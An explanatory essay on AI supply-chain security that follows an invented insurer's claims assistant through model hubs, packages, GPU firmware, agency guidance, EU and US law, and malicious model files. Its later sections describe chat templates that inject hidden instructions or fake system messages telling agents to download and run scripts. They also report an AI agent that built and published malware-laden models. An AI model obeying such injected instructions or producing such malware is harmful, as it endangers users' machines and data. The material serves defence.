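# Supply-chain and hardware dependencies in AI security, and why they need continuous monitoring

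## What an AI system depends on

An AI system is a working product that contains a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Hardly any company builds every part of a system itself. The operator, which is the company that runs the system, may get its model from one supplier, its software from hundreds of others, and its chips from makers it never deals with. Each of these is a dependency, meaning anything a system needs that its operator did not make or does not control. Most dependencies have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies, which the operator did not choose. Direct and transitive dependencies together form the system's supply chain. A change anywhere in the supply chain can change the system, and the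 operator may learn of it late or not at all.

### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant for its claims department. The assistant summarises each customer's letter, compares it with the policy and drafts a reply, which a human handler sends or rewrites. The insurer uses an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. It has trained the model a little further on old claims and runs it on GPU servers rented from a cloud company. A gateway library passes most letters to this model and sends the difficult ones to a stronger model that an AI lab hosts on its own machines.

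The insurer is invented, but its arrangement is common. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage and with heavy reliance on outside providers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the results, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 21% of respondents trained models further on internal data and 27% used pre-trained models unchanged. In early 2025, Allianz's staff assistant offered OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both hosted on Microsoft's cloud. By November 2026, Allianz described the same assistant as built on an Amazon service, so the supplier had apparently changed, though it is possible that only the description had.

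Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each node in a model's network affects the next. Training adjusts the weights, and the file that stores them determines what the model does. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The insurer used a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small extra file, called an adapter. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on.

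The base model came from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. On Hugging Face, the largest hub, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, and Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) reported 2.9 million repositories by July 2026 in *modelDNA*. A package registry does the same job for software. The insurer's engineers get the gateway library from PyPI, the registry for the Python language, and one command installs the library and everything it depends on. Packages often reach a registry through a release pipeline, an automated system that tests, builds, signs and publishes each new version. The pipeline holds the publishing credentials, so anyone who controls it can change what users install.

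LiteLLM is a real gateway of the kind the insurer uses. It gives one interface to more than 100 model providers, stores the customer's keys to them and records each request. Real Python's *LiteLLM* page explains that moving from a hosted model to a local one means changing the model's name in the code. If a popular gateway library contains malicious code, every request passes through that code. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes this risk as technically mundane but severe in its consequences. The gateway also brings in transitive dependencies. LiteLLM's *Getting Started* page offers a package with fewer mandatory dependencies, which suggests that some users don't need everything the full version installs.

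An AI system's software runs on accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. Nvidia designs many of them but owns no chip factories. It relies on outside foundries, according to the Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa. Chips and boards also run firmware, low-level software beneath the operating system. For a single eight-GPU server, the release notes in NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.5* list firmware for parts from Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia as well as Nvidia's own. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains how the server's operator, which for the insurer is the cloud company, can replace firmware over the network through a small management controller on the board. The July 2026 release in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* fixed a memory leak in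 the controller, updated the keys that the server uses to check its start-up software, and included security updates for the GPUs. Such notices are for people who run servers, and a tenant may never see one.

The stronger model is a hosted service, which means the lab runs it and the insurer never holds the file. The insurer sends text to the model and gets text back over the internet through an application programming interface (API).

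| Part | Who makes it | Who can change it | How the insurer would learn of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's training data | The model's developer, from the web and other sources | The developer, and the owners of the sources it copies | Only from the developer's documentation, if any |
| Base model's weights | The developer, or someone who modified the developer's model | Whoever controls the uploader's account on the hub | A new revision on the hub, or a hash that no longer matches |
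| Gateway and other packages | Companies and volunteer projects | Maintainers, and anyone with their publishing credentials | Release notes and version numbers; for transitive packages, often nothing unless the insurer keeps a list |
| Accelerators | Nvidia and its foundries | The makers, before delivery; the cloud company, by swapping machines | The maker's security bulletins, or a notice from the cloud company |
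| Firmware and drivers | Nvidia and many component makers | The cloud company, using the makers' updates | A maintenance notice, if the contract requires one |
| Hosted model | The AI lab | The lab, at any time | The lab's announcement, or answers that start to differ |

The insurer's two models differ in who can change them. Its downloaded copy stays the same whatever happens on the hub, which also means the developer cannot recall or repair it. The lab can repair its hosted model for every customer in an afternoon, but a change to that model can break the insurer's carefully tested prompts just as quickly. Although the adapter is stored on a rented disk, it is the insurer's own work and so is not a dependency.

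### Dependency, vulnerability, compromise and outage

A dependency is a relation, and a perfectly healthy one is still a dependency. Three different things can go wrong with it.

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions, most of which describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger. If a programming mistake in the gateway lets a crafted request read the stored keys, the gateway has a vulnerability, even if no one ever sends that request. A compromise is a deliberate alteration, such as when someone steals a maintainer's password and publishes a version of the gateway that copies the keys to a server abroad. An outage happens when a part stops working or becomes unavailable, which can occur without a flaw or an attacker. For example, the cloud region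 may go down, or the lab may retire the hosted model.

The distinction between a vulnerability, a compromise and an outage matters because their remedies conflict. The usual remedy for a vulnerability is to install the newest version quickly, but this is also how a compromised release gets in. After a compromise, the insurer needs an older version and new keys. In an outage, it needs a substitute it has already tested.

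Researchers do not always distinguish vulnerable models from compromised ones. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public scanning database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in at least one project. They call all the flagged models vulnerable, but their categories include malicious code and planted backdoors, which are compromises. A model's name in a source file also does not prove that anyone runs the model. Still, Nguyen and colleagues mined the non-test Python files for recurring patterns of use and found none that checked the origin of the models the code depended on.

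Security practitioners classify the resulting harm by which of three properties is lost. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information; the insurer loses it if code in the gateway copies out the medical reports attached to injury claims. Integrity means that nobody alters information or systems without authority; it fails if someone changes the weights so that the assistant recommends paying any claim containing a certain phrase. Availability means timely and reliable access; it fails if the insurer can no longer reach the hosted model and difficult letters pile up, even if no data has been leaked or altered. Loss of integrity is probably the hardest for the insurer to notice, because the assistant still produces fluent drafts.

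### Four layers, and how much is in them

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides the software behind an AI system into four layers. The data acquisition layer collects, cleans and labels data. The model training layer turns that data into weights. The integration and inference layer combines the weights with prompts, filters and outside tools, and serves answers to users. The fourth layer is a shared substrate that supports the other three, made up of operating systems, containers (packaged software environments), release pipelines and logging tools. Security agencies sort the parts a little differently, and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* lists hardware and third-party services under separate headings.

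Across the layers, Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts, transformations and infrastructure. An artifact is a lasting object such as a dataset or a weights file. A transformation is a process that makes one artifact from others, and infrastructure is what the process runs on. In the insurer's case, fine-tuning is a transformation that produces the adapter from the base weights and the old claims, and it runs on rented infrastructure.

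To measure the chain, they assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, all with documented production use and at least one for every function in the four layers. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies raises the count to 11,508 packages. These add 309 million lines, nearly four for every line in the chosen projects, and bring the total to about 392 million. The shared substrate accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects, so most of the directly chosen code is not specific to AI.

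A language model helped propose the candidate projects, and another team would surely choose a somewhat different 48. The count is too low for the stack it describes because it leaves out GPU drivers and the transitive dependencies of projects in C and C++. It is too high for the insurer, which trains nothing from scratch and so installs only part of such a stack. But the developer of its base model and the lab that provides its hosted model must run similar stacks, and the insurer relies on those without a list of what they contain.

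### Where AI chains differ from ordinary software

Much of this would be true of any large software product. What is peculiar to AI comes from the weights.

An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by building the program again from its published source code and comparing the result with the published file. If the two match bit for bit, nobody slipped anything in during the build. This check does not normally work for an AI model, because repeating the training does not produce exactly the same weights. Computer arithmetic rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when the machine adds first and 1 when it subtracts first. GPUs sum long lists of numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the tiny differences build up over millions of training steps. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm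 that the insurer received the file the developer published. It cannot confirm that the training run was clean, since an honest rerun would give a different hash anyway. Cesarano and Monperrus treat this variation as inherent to training, which is slightly too strong, because engineers can force a small run on fixed hardware to repeat exactly. Nobody outside a large lab could do this for a leading model, so the insurer cannot verify one by repeating its training.

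Models also tend to have several ancestors. People fine-tune a published model, compress it by storing its numbers at lower precision (quantization), or train a smaller model to imitate its outputs (distillation), and then others start from the result. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, over five generations. Merging blends several models directly. In a common method each weight of the merged model is

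W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B),

where B is the weight in the shared base model, W₁ and W₂ are the same weight in two fine-tuned versions, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the proportions. If B is 0.20, the two versions have 0.26 and 0.18, and each λ is one half, the merged weight is 0.22. Nothing about 0.22 shows where it came from, and a fault in either parent may come through, diluted or not.

Like a merged model, ordinary software can have many parents, since it draws on many libraries at once, although Cesarano and Monperrus say each product of an ordinary build has only one. The two differ in their records, because a build tool cannot fetch a library unless someone has named it, whereas a merged model works without any record of its parents. Hugging Face has an optional field for a model's parent, but nobody verifies it, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60% of the models there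 document no parentage. By Laufer and colleagues' count, about a third lack even a model card, the hub's standard description page. Even the descent of a big company's model can be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group published statistical evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from a model by Alibaba. Huawei denied it, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

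The difference with the widest consequences is that nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its file. An engineer can compare two versions of the gateway library line by line and see what changed, but comparing two versions of the weights shows that millions of numbers changed and almost nothing about how the assistant will now handle a burst-pipe claim. The insurer has to run the assistant to find out, and its tests cover only the cases the testers thought to try.

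Version numbers are also less useful for AI systems than for other software. The adapter needs its exact base model, and the prompts assume that answers come back in a certain format, but package managers don't record or enforce either requirement. When parts become incompatible, the claims assistant keeps answering, a little worse than before, whereas ordinary software often crashes with an error message. The insurer can restore the old versions if the cause is in its own parts, but not if the lab has replaced the hosted model and no longer serves the old one.

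## What the security agencies recommend and the argument behind it

National cybersecurity agencies have published a good deal of advice for organisations in the insurer's position. The two documents that deal most directly with the supply chain are a French-led risk analysis from February 2025 and an Australian-led guide from October 2025, which Australia reissued with partners in March 2026. Agencies from 23 countries signed at least one of them. Both recommend that organisations identify what their AI systems depend on, monitor those dependencies, and train staff to understand them. Neither gives a full argument for these steps, so the five-premise argument below is a reconstruction.

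### From secure development to supply chains

In November 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre released guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which they drew up with more than 20 international organisations. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) added advice for defence bodies and contractors that deploy AI systems from outside suppliers, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*.

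France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, prepared *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) for the Paris AI summit. Agencies from 18 other countries signed it, though none from the United States did. It describes three pillars of AI supply chains: computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Different companies supply each pillar, and some are much better at security than others. ANSSI and its partners ask organisations to map the whole chain, including the hardware and the origin of the datasets. They also ask for continuous monitoring and maintenance, arguing that many AI systems are "black boxes" whose faults are hard to trace. They recommend training everyone, including executives, because untrained people rely too much on automation and miss odd behaviour.

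ANSSI's checklist is more practical. It includes the financial health of suppliers, because a bankrupt supplier stops issuing fixes. It also covers whether the organisation could get its data back from a provider, how long that would take, and how the organisation would carry on without any AI.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) goes into more detail, dividing the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. For most of the risks, it gives a "key question" that a buyer can ask a supplier, such as how the supplier verifies that a saved model is not compromised. It recommends validating models on retrieval and then monitoring their performance continuously.

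Seven agencies joined the March 2026 edition: those of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and the NSA. The official list of changes, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), records new sections on assessing the supply chain's integrity, revising risk management, quarantining outside data and testing model performance. The insurer would keep a new dataset on isolated machines until it had passed automated tests. It would also test the claims assistant periodically and protect the reference answers for those tests, since an attacker who can alter them can hide a change in the model.

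In the 2026 edition, which NCSC-NZ also hosts, the agencies tell organisations to require and maintain bills of materials (machine-readable lists of components) for both the software and the AI parts of a system, and to keep a registry of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. The 2025 edition reported that AI-related leaks had affected about 65% of organisations and data poisoning, the malicious alteration of training data, about 25%. The 2026 edition replaces these survey figures with "the majority" and "several", without explanation, which leaves the guide with no measure of how common these attacks are. Perhaps the agencies had come to doubt the surveys, which would be reasonable, as victims of data poisoning often cannot know that it has happened.

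In both editions, the agencies are too optimistic in suggesting that users could build a model from its published components and confirm the result with a checksum. This works for the software around a model but hardly ever for the model itself, because retraining rarely reproduces the same weights.

The latest document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), was written by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as email or databases. The agencies warn that attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name close to a trusted one. They also warn that agents may load new packages while they run, so any list of dependencies can go out of date during a task. They recommend a trusted registry of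 third-party components and an allow list of specific tools and versions.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why a minor component can matter. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The insurer's assistant only drafts letters, so a similar compromise would do less damage than in a system that pays claims without a human handler.

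### The argument in five premises

The case for continuous monitoring and expert staff can be put like this:

1. Operators cannot inspect most of what they depend on.
2. Components, or what people know about them, change after approval.
3. Harm can come faster than a periodic review.
4. Monitoring gives warning early enough to reduce the harm.
5. Reading the warnings takes specialised knowledge.

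Therefore, organisations should monitor their dependencies continuously and keep people who understand them.

Each premise rules out a cheaper policy. If the insurer could inspect everything and nothing ever changed, one thorough check at purchase would be enough. If things changed but harm came slowly, a yearly review would do. If monitoring gave no useful warning, the insurer would do better to spend the money on limiting damage. If anyone could interpret the alerts, it would not need specialists. The conclusion also requires the benefit to be worth the cost, which the agencies leave each organisation to judge in its risk assessment. None of the agencies defines "continuous" in hours or days.

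Two of the premises, the speed of harm and the value of early warning, are factual and have to be tested against incidents and measurements. The agencies plainly believe that time is getting shorter. Executive Gov's *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era* reports that in June 2026 the heads of the same five countries' cybersecurity agencies warned that AI is narrowing the gap between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The other three premises can be tested largely by reasoning.

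### Can operators inspect what they depend on?

Until recently, there seemed to be too much code for people to review in full. The reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus assembled has about 392 million lines, which would take one person 490 years to read carefully at 500 lines an hour and 1,600 hours a year. In January 2025, the NSA, CISA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, released recommendations for closing what they called the "software understanding gap".

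AI has since weakened the argument from volume. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously undetected vulnerabilities, some up to 30 years old (National Law Review, *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI*, 2026). An insurer that can rent such a model no longer needs the 490 years. So perhaps operators can inspect their dependencies but haven't started.

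This objection is largely right for open-source software, where the premise should be dropped. The premise still holds for other components because volume was never the only obstacle. The insurer cannot inspect the hosted model because it never holds the file. It rents its servers, so it may have no right to examine their firmware, let alone the chips. It holds the weights of its open-weight model, but reading them doesn't tell it how the model will behave. Operators therefore lack access to some parts and cannot interpret others, and these include the parts on which the assistant's answers most depend.

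This is hard to reconcile with one line in an appendix to the agent guidance, where the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to use only components that the owner "fully understands". Taken literally, that advice would rule out every large language model, and the same agencies call agents' decision-making opaque. A more workable reading is that the owner should understand what a component can access, what it may trigger, and what happens if it misbehaves. The insurer can know all of this without understanding the model's weights.

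### Do approved parts change?

Some parts obviously change, especially the packages and the hosted model. The agencies also mention ownership, which may change while the product stays the same.

The insurer could prevent unnoticed changes by pinning its packages, which means fixing the exact version or hash of each one. It could also keep its own copy of the weights, test the combination once and then leave it unchanged. Components that never change would seem to need no further monitoring.

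Pinning protects the insurer from a malicious new release, which is a serious benefit, but it doesn't protect against flaws already in the pinned version. The old flaws that Mythos found had been in the software for years. Once such a flaw is disclosed, an unchanged copy becomes more dangerous because attackers can learn of it. Pinning also delays the repair, and a hosted model can be pinned only as long as its supplier keeps the old version available.

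How often this matters depends on the size of the system. Suppose, for illustration, that one package in a hundred has a serious flaw disclosed each year. An AI lab whose stack has the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted would then get about 115 notices a year, or a little over two a week. An insurer with 300 packages would get three a year. The premise is true of both, but the lab is under far more pressure. The insurer might handle its three notices without a dedicated team, provided that someone sees them when they arrive.

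### Does reading the warnings take an expert?

After assessing the defences of two organisations, CISA concluded that processes, communication and organisational structure matter as much as tools for catching a breach early. It advised building good monitoring baselines and filtering alerts better, as Executive Gov reported. A baseline is a record of normal behaviour, so whoever makes one for the claims assistant has to know how it normally behaves.

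The strongest objection is that the insurer can buy this knowledge or automate it. Cloud companies patch their own firmware, security firms watch alerts for thousands of customers, and the five countries' agency heads recommend AI tools for tracking unusual behaviour. A model that can find a 30-year-old flaw can surely explain a security notice to a claims manager. CISA's conclusion also supports the objection a little, since the problem it describes is poor communication between departments, not a shortage of specialists.

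Much of this is correct, so the premise is weaker than the agencies' advice on training might suggest. Outsiders can explain what a flaw does, but they won't necessarily know that the insurer's adapter works only with one base model, or that letters about storm damage triple every January. Someone must also have the authority to switch the assistant off on a Friday afternoon. An outside monitoring firm is another dependency, and the insurer needs to know enough to notice if the firm's work is poor. The insurer therefore needs access to specialised knowledge and at least one person inside who knows the system well enough to apply that knowledge, but it doesn't need to employ a specialist in every layer.

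What that knowledge consists of varies a good deal from part to part.

| Part | A possible warning | What someone must know to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The owner of a public dataset reports that outsiders altered it | Which models learned from the dataset, and whether the altered portion could affect claims |
| Model | Scores on a fixed set of test letters fall | How far scores vary by chance, and how tampering differs from ordinary decline |
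| Software | A notice describes a flaw in a transitive package | Whether the assistant ever runs the faulty code |
| Hardware and firmware | The GPU maker issues a security bulletin | Which firmware the rented servers run, and whether another tenant could exploit the flaw |
| Hosted service | Usage suddenly doubles | Whether staff are busy, a program is stuck in a loop, or someone is copying data out |

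In joint guidance from October 2026, CISA and four allied agencies suggest feeding counts of tokens, the small units of text by which providers usually charge, into security monitoring because a spike may mean that data is leaving (Executive Gov, *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*). Some problems also arise in the connections between components. In its advice on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, the NSA warns that nobody can fix certain weaknesses at a single endpoint (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*). Someone who understands only the model or only the tool could miss these weaknesses.

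### Is AI hardware special?

A sceptic could cite the agencies to argue that securing AI hardware takes no special expertise. In both editions of the Australian-led guide, the agencies say that most risks to AI hardware "mirror those found in conventional cyber systems". The measures they recommend are also conventional: signed drivers and firmware, verified start-up, logging, and a separate network for managing the machines. The hardware section is short and barely changed between October and March. The sceptic would conclude that the insurer's existing IT staff should be able to cope, since the agencies studied the matter and saw so little to add.

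The sceptic is right that looking after a GPU server draws far more on general hardware security than on understanding how models learn, and a company that already secures its servers well has most of what it needs. But NCSC-NZ and its partners add that accelerators bring extra points of attack through their own drivers and firmware. Familiar types of flaw are still easy to overlook in an unfamiliar product, especially on a server with firmware from seven manufacturers. Other official work suggests that the subject needs more than half a page. NIST has released a draft analysis of security in AI data centres for comment, and the NSA publishes a separate series on protecting military microelectronics from adversaries. For a tenant such as the insurer, the cloud company has most of the useful expertise, and the insurer's task is to ask what that company checks.

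### Who has the expertise

Governments have set up specialist bodies to work on AI security. The NSA's AI Security Center, created in 2023, develops best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, according to an article on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests leading models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that it could test the models' capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing for the British government.

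The two American bodies may appear under other names. An executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By October 2026, CAISI had become CAISSI and the NSA's centre had become the Super Intelligence Security Center, as Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* shows.

These bodies study models and write advice, but they do not monitor the insurer's gateway library, and a small organisation cannot call them about an odd result. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs US agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Other small organisations have to rely on their suppliers and their own staff.

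The cheapest step for a small firm is to give the AI system less access, so that a compromised part can do less harm even if nobody understands the warning about it. New Business, a British site for smaller firms, lists this alongside using short-lived credentials, knowing one's dependencies and watching for unusual activity. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* recommends using the Australian-led guide as a source of questions for vendors, which a firm can start doing without technical skill. A small insurer could put those questions in its contracts, require prompt notice of incidents, name one employee to receive the notices, and practise handling claims by hand for a day.

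### What the law requires

None of the agency documents is binding, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is, and it covers most hardware and software products on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a first alert within 24 hours of learning of a problem and a fuller account within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and a final report on an incident is due within a month.

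The reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers have actually used and leaves out those the maker patched first, according to TechTarget, though it extends to organisations that look after open-source software. The clock starts when the manufacturer learns of the problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says a customer complaint or a news story is enough to start it, but manufacturers need not search their old products for problems. A manufacturer that looks less closely may therefore have less to report. The Act's full product rules, which include handling vulnerabilities, apply only from December 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says "all entities" must now report, but the Commission places the duty on manufacturers. The insurer is a user, so it benefits from the rule without having to report under it.

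The EU's AI Act comes closer to a monitoring duty, since it will require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor how those systems operate. The duty is not yet in force, because an amendment published on 24 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For some other high-risk systems the date is in 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance, so an assistant that only drafts claims letters probably falls outside it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already applies to EU insurers. Since January 2025 it has required financial firms to manage the risks of outside technology suppliers and keep a register of their contracts.

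The United States has moved away from a uniform rule. Before using certain software products, federal agencies used to need the producer to sign a declaration of secure development practices on a common CISA form. Officials called this declaration an attestation, but it was a company's statement, unrelated to the cryptographic attestations that hardware produces. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and faulted it for ignoring insecure hardware.

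The change weakens the case for monitoring less than it may seem to. A declaration signed at the time of sale cannot cover what people discover afterwards. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write security policies that match their own risks. Using the form and asking a supplier for a bill of materials are now optional. Vought adds that an agency requesting a bill of materials for a cloud platform should ask for a list of what is running in production, which may no longer be what the supplier originally sold.

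## Malicious code inside model files

The insurer's base model came from a public hub. Files downloaded from a hub can contain malicious code, which runs on the computer that opens them and can steal passwords or install other programs. The model's weights can also cause harmful behaviour. Malicious code is easier to prevent, because a file format can exclude code but cannot guarantee that the weights are safe.

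### Why opening a model can run a program

Model weights are only numbers, so a file that stores them doesn't need to contain instructions. Many model files contain them anyway because they use pickle, Python's general-purpose method for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved object. A step can call a function by name, and the format itself doesn't limit which function. An attacker can therefore add a step that starts a program when someone opens the file, before the model is even used. PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for building models, relied on pickle for years.

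A model can also come with its own Python code. Developers sometimes include it because the standard libraries don't yet support a new network design. They put the code in the model's repository and name it in a configuration file. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. The code can then run before the library reads any weights, so a safe weights file gives no protection against it. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research on malicious configuration files that cause code to run during loading without any change to the model file.

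The safetensors format stores only weights. The file begins with a header that lists each tensor (a block of numbers) with its shape, number type and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies these numbers into memory, and the format has no step for calling a function. The loader also rejects a file if the tensors listed in the header don't fill the rest of it exactly, so an attacker cannot append anything. But safetensors protects only the weights file, and a repository usually contains other files.

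### Chat templates and unused bytes

People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and a chat template into one file. A language model reads a single stream of text. The chat template, a small program written in a templating language called Jinja, builds that stream by combining the operator's instructions, the user's message and the earlier replies, with markers showing who wrote each part.

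A malicious template can try to break out of Jinja and run commands on the computer. Running the template in a restricted environment prevents this. A subtler attack uses the template's normal function of adding text. For example, if a customer's letter contains a word the attacker has chosen, the template can add an instruction that the model reads but the claims handler never sees. The restricted environment doesn't block this because templates are allowed to add text.

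Pillar Security (2025) described this attack and showed that a hub's page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. The company told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, in June 2025. Neither classed it as a vulnerability in its platform, and both left users to vet models. That was partly reasonable, because templates legitimately contain conditions and added text, and no simple rule separates good ones from bad. But a hub's page should still show the same template as the file.

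Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*, a later study of 18 models and four inference engines (the programs that run models), argues that anyone who reads a tampered template can spot the injected conditions, but that hardly anyone treats templates as security-relevant code. The insurer could compare its template with the original developer's in a few minutes.

GGUF's other weak point is the end of the file. The header lists where each tensor is, and the software reads only those positions. It ignores anything after the last tensor and gives no warning, so an attacker can attach a whole program there. The program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

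### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

In November 2026 an attacker used both hiding places together. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of every public model repository on Hugging Face, run on 26 November for a project called Malspark. The scan covered 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 held GGUF files. Five were malicious, and by 27 November they had 2,428 downloads in total.

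Two of the five came from one account and made up 1,946 of the downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected developers to release. The other two held working "uncensored" models whose files contained, after the last tensor, a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control. Their templates were clean for four days, until the account replaced them with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted the command into Windows' command tool, it would unpack and start the trojan.

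The other account's three models targeted AI agents and contained no hidden program. When a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands might follow this instruction without any action by its user.

The phrase "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong. Loading any of the five models does no harm by itself, one person can account for several downloads, and anyone who downloaded the first two models before 26 November received the trojan without the template that activates it. Nobody has reported how many people pasted the command.

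Downloads had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face took the repositories down on 29 November, according to the Hong Kong journalist 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a file with an identical hash was still available that day from Ollama, another source of models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Removing a file from a hub also doesn't delete the copies on users' disks.

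The case supports the premise that components change after approval. An insurer that reviewed one of these templates on 23 November would have approved it. Pinning the exact version would have kept out the altered template but not the trojan, which was in the file from the start.

### Fake releases, an AI agent and reused names

Some attackers put malicious code in a script that accompanies the model instead of in the model file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the security company found on 7 May 2026. The copy had a similar name and almost the same description, but it told users to run an included script. While the script printed fake training output, it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site that led to a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.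 Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository, and a scan of the repository could not show what users would receive.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-like patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The names are good evidence that the likes were fake but weaker evidence that the downloads were, so the number of real victims is unknown. Because popularity can be faked, the insurer shouldn't treat it as a sign that a model is safe.

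The security company JFrog reported on 24 November 2026 that an AI agent had published a malicious model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent ran on GPT-5.4 and uploaded a fake Llama model with malicious code in custom Python classes, pickle files and the chat template. Fourteen seconds later, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face.

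Within five hours, the same account had published another fake model. This one had no weights, and Hugging Face did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Current default settings in PyTorch and Transformers would have blocked the pickle files and the template, but not the custom classes if a user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. The code sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository. Model servers often need to connect to Hugging Face, so a firewall that blocks only unfamiliar sites would have let the data out.

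The agent was clumsy, but it could try again quickly, and other attackers already operate at scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in late November JFrog counted 3,501 fake demonstration pages and 201 model repositories on Hugging Face, in a campaign that led visitors to malware. Some of the repositories were empty. JFrog's researchers think the attackers expect each batch to last only a couple of days and keep the next one ready.

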